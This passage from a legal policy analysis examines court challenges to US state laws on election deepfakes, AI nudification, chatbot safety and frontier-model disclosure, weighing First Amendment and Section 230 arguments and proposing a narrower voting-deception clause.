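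California argued that AB 2655 did not treat platforms as publishers, because it gave them no choice about what to remove. FIRE and TechFreedom called this "chutzpah". Their criticism seems right, since California's argument would let a state escape Section 230 by ordering a removal. California also compared its rule with laws against distributing child abuse images. The two groups replied that a federal court had applied Section 230 even to a state criminal law on that subject, as enforced against online services for what users posted.

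California appealed on 19 September 2025. In January 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655, according to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*. Its opponents replied in March that the state had not proved the targeted content had "ever deceived a single voter". The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute had recorded no decision as of August.

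That month a Ninth Circuit panel ruled in another case, *California v. Meta*, that a platform cannot appeal immediately when a court rejects its Section 230 defence early in a lawsuit. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) warned that services would have to fight long and costly cases. The decision matters most to platforms that a state sues first. X avoided that position by challenging AB 2655 before California had enforced it.

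### Montana and Minnesota

Montana's SB 25, passed in 2025, forbids deepfakes of candidates within 60 days of an election. Former legislator Dan Bartel and his political committee sued after facing complaints, since dismissed, over mailers that showed candidates holding pride flags. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters ruled that the law probably violated the plaintiffs' First Amendment rights, pointing in part to its exceptions for satire and parody, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*. Exceptions that protect speakers can also weaken a law, because officials must examine each message to decide whether it qualifies.

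The ruling in Watters protected only the plaintiffs. The Supreme Court had limited the power of district judges to block a law for everyone, so Montana can still enforce SB 25 against other people. Mendez's order on AB 2839 likewise protects only the three people and organisations that sued. Counts of states with election deepfake laws therefore include some states whose laws judges have found unconstitutional. Those laws may still discourage speakers who cannot afford a lawsuit.

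Minnesota passed its law in 2023, before the Biden robocall. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, challenged it in September 2024, but a judge refused them a preliminary injunction, partly because Franson had waited more than a year to sue. X Corp. has sued separately. The state argues that the judge should dismiss that case because X faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Hawaii lost a similar argument because it never promised not to enforce its law against the plaintiffs and because the law also let candidates and voters' groups sue.

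| Law | Defect that the judge found | Position of the case |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 | Harm only "reasonably likely", and labels too large for satire | State cannot enforce it against the three plaintiffs |
| California's AB 2655 | Made platforms remove users' posts, contrary to Section 230 | On appeal, with the state agreeing not to enforce it |
| Hawaii's Act 191 | "Reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate | Permanent injunction against the state |
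| Montana's SB 25 | Probable First Amendment violation, partly because of satire exceptions | State cannot enforce it against the plaintiffs for now |
| Minnesota's election deepfake law | No ruling on X's claims | X's suit pending |

### Minnesota's nudification ban

Minnesota's nudification law prohibits using AI to turn a picture of a real person into a sexual image. The state Senate passed it unanimously, only one House member voted against, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026. Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can seek damages. Three days before the law took effect on 1 August, xAI sued, calling the law an "overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression".

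On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law. A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction normally has to show that it will probably win, that it will suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, and that the balance of harms and the public interest favour granting one. CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports that the judge found xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as writing that "the balance of equities weighs heavily in favor of the state".

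None of this settles whether the ban is constitutional. xAI could still win if the text covers images made with the consent of the people in them, or if a general image editor cannot comply without refusing much lawful work. But the judge's weighing of harms shows how much a law's subject matters. In the election cases the injured party was a speaker who wanted to criticise a politician, whereas in Minnesota the judge weighed a company's interest in selling a feature against the interests of people who had never agreed to be depicted with it.

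Older laws suggest that Minnesota has a reasonable chance. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the state's supreme court applied strict scrutiny and still upheld a ban on sharing real intimate images without consent. Deepfakes differ because the image is false, so a state cannot rely on the victim's privacy in the same way. But the victim did not consent in either case. Counter-speech, the remedy that Mendez and Park preferred for politics, also does little for a person whose classmates are passing round a fake nude, because telling them that it is fake does not undo the humiliation.

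Section 230 is also less of an obstacle here than it was for AB 2655, because xAI's own system generates Grok's images, while the platforms in the California case hosted other people's work.

### The Take It Down Act's removal duty

The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove users' posts. Section 230 does not prevent this, because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes. The First Amendment is therefore the main ground for a challenge.

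EFF and other critics accept that victims need help but object to how the removal duty works. A platform has 48 hours to respond, which leaves little time to check whether a request is honest. It is not liable for removing lawful material in good faith, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against it for leaving unlawful material up. Copyright law, the usual model for such systems, lets the person who posted the material contest its removal and penalises knowingly false complaints. The Act has no comparable procedure. President Trump gave critics an example of possible misuse in March 2025, when he told Congress that he intended to use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

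The duty's design makes it hard to challenge in court. A user whose lawful post is removed would have to show that the government was responsible for a private company's decision. The platforms could sue more easily, but Meta, Snap and others endorsed the Act. Congress could answer most of the criticism by adding a right to contest removals and a penalty for false requests, without reducing protection for genuine victims.

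### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Chatbot laws first raise the question of whether the First Amendment covers a chatbot's output. Judge Anne Conway considered it in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer's death. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output and its users' right to receive it. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech, and she let most of Megan Garcia's claims proceed. However, she allowed the company to rely on its users' First Amendment rights.

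The ruling was provisional, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it. If other judges decide that AI output is not speech, states will have wide freedom to regulate it. Otherwise, courts will assess each provision separately.

A ban like AB 1064 would be the most vulnerable in court. The trade group CCIA cited *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) against it. California lost that case, which concerned violent video games, partly because its studies did not show that the games made children aggressive. The evidence about chatbots and suicide has the same weakness because it consists largely of allegations in lawsuits, so it may persuade a legislature but not a court applying strict scrutiny.

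Rules on product design have better prospects in court. Time limits and restrictions on notifications apply whatever the chatbot writes, so a judge might treat them as content-neutral. Limits on children's access to sexual material also have legal support. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornography sites check visitors' ages, applying a more lenient test than strict scrutiny. Requiring companies to refer suicidal users to a crisis service compels them to convey a message, but the message is short and factual.

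Technology companies also have to bring evidence. The trade group NetChoice challenged a California law on addictive social media feeds but failed to block its main provision because it had not shown how each company's feed worked or why it was expressive. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation* welcomes this as the end of industry victories based on "flimsy records". A company that wanted a court to strike down all of Adam's Law might similarly have to explain how its chatbot composes replies, which developers usually prefer to keep private.

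Lawsuits against chatbot laws are still likely. FIRE and TechFreedom list challenges they have brought or supported against social media child-safety laws in California, Utah and Mississippi, and many of the same arguments would apply to chatbots.

### Frontier laws and compelled disclosure

Frontier laws require companies to publish information but don't restrict anyone's political opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with X against a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Mendez and Park both cited the decision for the principle that even a transparency rule faces strict scrutiny if it compels non-commercial speech.

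A developer could use that decision to challenge SB 53, which requires it to publish a safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments. It could argue that the law forces it to give opinions on a disputed subject, the likelihood of catastrophe. California could reply that the documents describe the company's own product and precautions, as a label or safety notice does. This defence is stronger than the one the state had for its social media law, because a company's security measures are less politically divisive than its definition of hate speech.

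Requirements for audits, secure storage of model weights and the ability to shut a model down regulate conduct more than speech, so they are easier to defend against a First Amendment challenge. Legislators had removed the audits and the shutdown duty from California's frontier proposals by the time Newsom signed one, leaving mostly disclosure requirements. The changes that made the bill acceptable to companies may therefore have left it more open to such a challenge. SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models would probably have been its hardest provision to defend, at least for developers who publish their models openly, because courts have treated publishing software code as speech.

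Developers have less reason to sue over frontier laws than Kohls had to sue over AB 2839. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and the leading companies had already published frameworks. xAI is a more likely plaintiff because it has already sued Minnesota and Colorado over their AI laws.

### Haste or subject

The best evidence that haste caused the defeats comes from California. If Kohls's lawyers are right, legislators removed the satire exemption during the bill's passage, in coordination with the governor's office, and this produced one of the defects that Mendez found. But legislators had introduced AB 2839 and AB 2655 months before the Harris video, and most of the other problems, such as the reference to electoral prospects, did not result from removing the exemption.

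Haste is a weaker explanation in Montana's case. The legislature passed SB 25 more than a year after the Biden robocall and included exceptions for satire, but a judge still found that the law was probably unconstitutional.

Courts have also struck down older laws on election lies that had nothing to do with AI. Mendez cited *Grimmett v. Freeman* (2023), in which a federal appeals court ruled against a decades-old North Carolina law on false "derogatory reports" about candidates. In 2016, another appeals court had struck down Ohio's ban on false campaign statements. These laws were not reactions to a deepfake, but they failed for similar reasons. Meanwhile, the Minnesota nudification ban, a new kind of law that came only months after the Grok scandal, remains in force.

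Political speech is therefore the better explanation for the losses, although careless drafting made the laws easier to strike down. The sample is small and not random, since the cases concern only four of the 33 states that have passed election deepfake laws, and the same organisations brought several of them. Lawyers choose sympathetic clients and badly written statutes, so the laws that nobody has challenged may be better written than the ones in court.

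Legislators can also learn from these defeats. In January 2026 the papers for Vermont's election deepfake bill, S.23, included a copy of *Kohls v Bonta*, the ruling on AB 2839.

### Redrafting a clause

Mendez suggested several ways to narrow AB 2839. A state could limit its law to false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting, or to falsehoods that actually interfere with voters. It could also let only candidates who had suffered actual harm sue. A clause based on the first suggestion might read:

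> No person may knowingly make a false statement of fact about when, where, how or whether an eligible voter may vote, with intent to prevent that voter from voting.

Hawaii's wording required courts to judge whether a speaker had ignored a risk to a candidate's prospects, which nobody can measure. This clause covers only statements about voting that the speaker knew were false. A joke about a governor's policies falls outside it, so the joke needs neither a label nor an exception for satire. The Supreme Court also indicated in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures.

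The clause does not mention AI. A human impressionist can mislead voters just as well, and a state that singled out AI would have to explain why. The clause would cover the Biden robocall's false message about voting in November. A conviction would still require proof of intent, and Steve Kramer claimed he meant the call as a warning.

The redrafted clause would not cover the fabricated video of Senator Jon Ossoff, because the video invents an opponent's words and doesn't concern how to vote. Ossoff would have to sue for defamation or use a law modelled on it. Public figures usually struggle to prove that a speaker knew a statement was false or ignored signs that it was, but the maker of a deepfake can hardly deny knowing that the scene never happened. A visible notice on the video would make it harder to show that it had deceived anyone, and a verdict would probably come long after the election.
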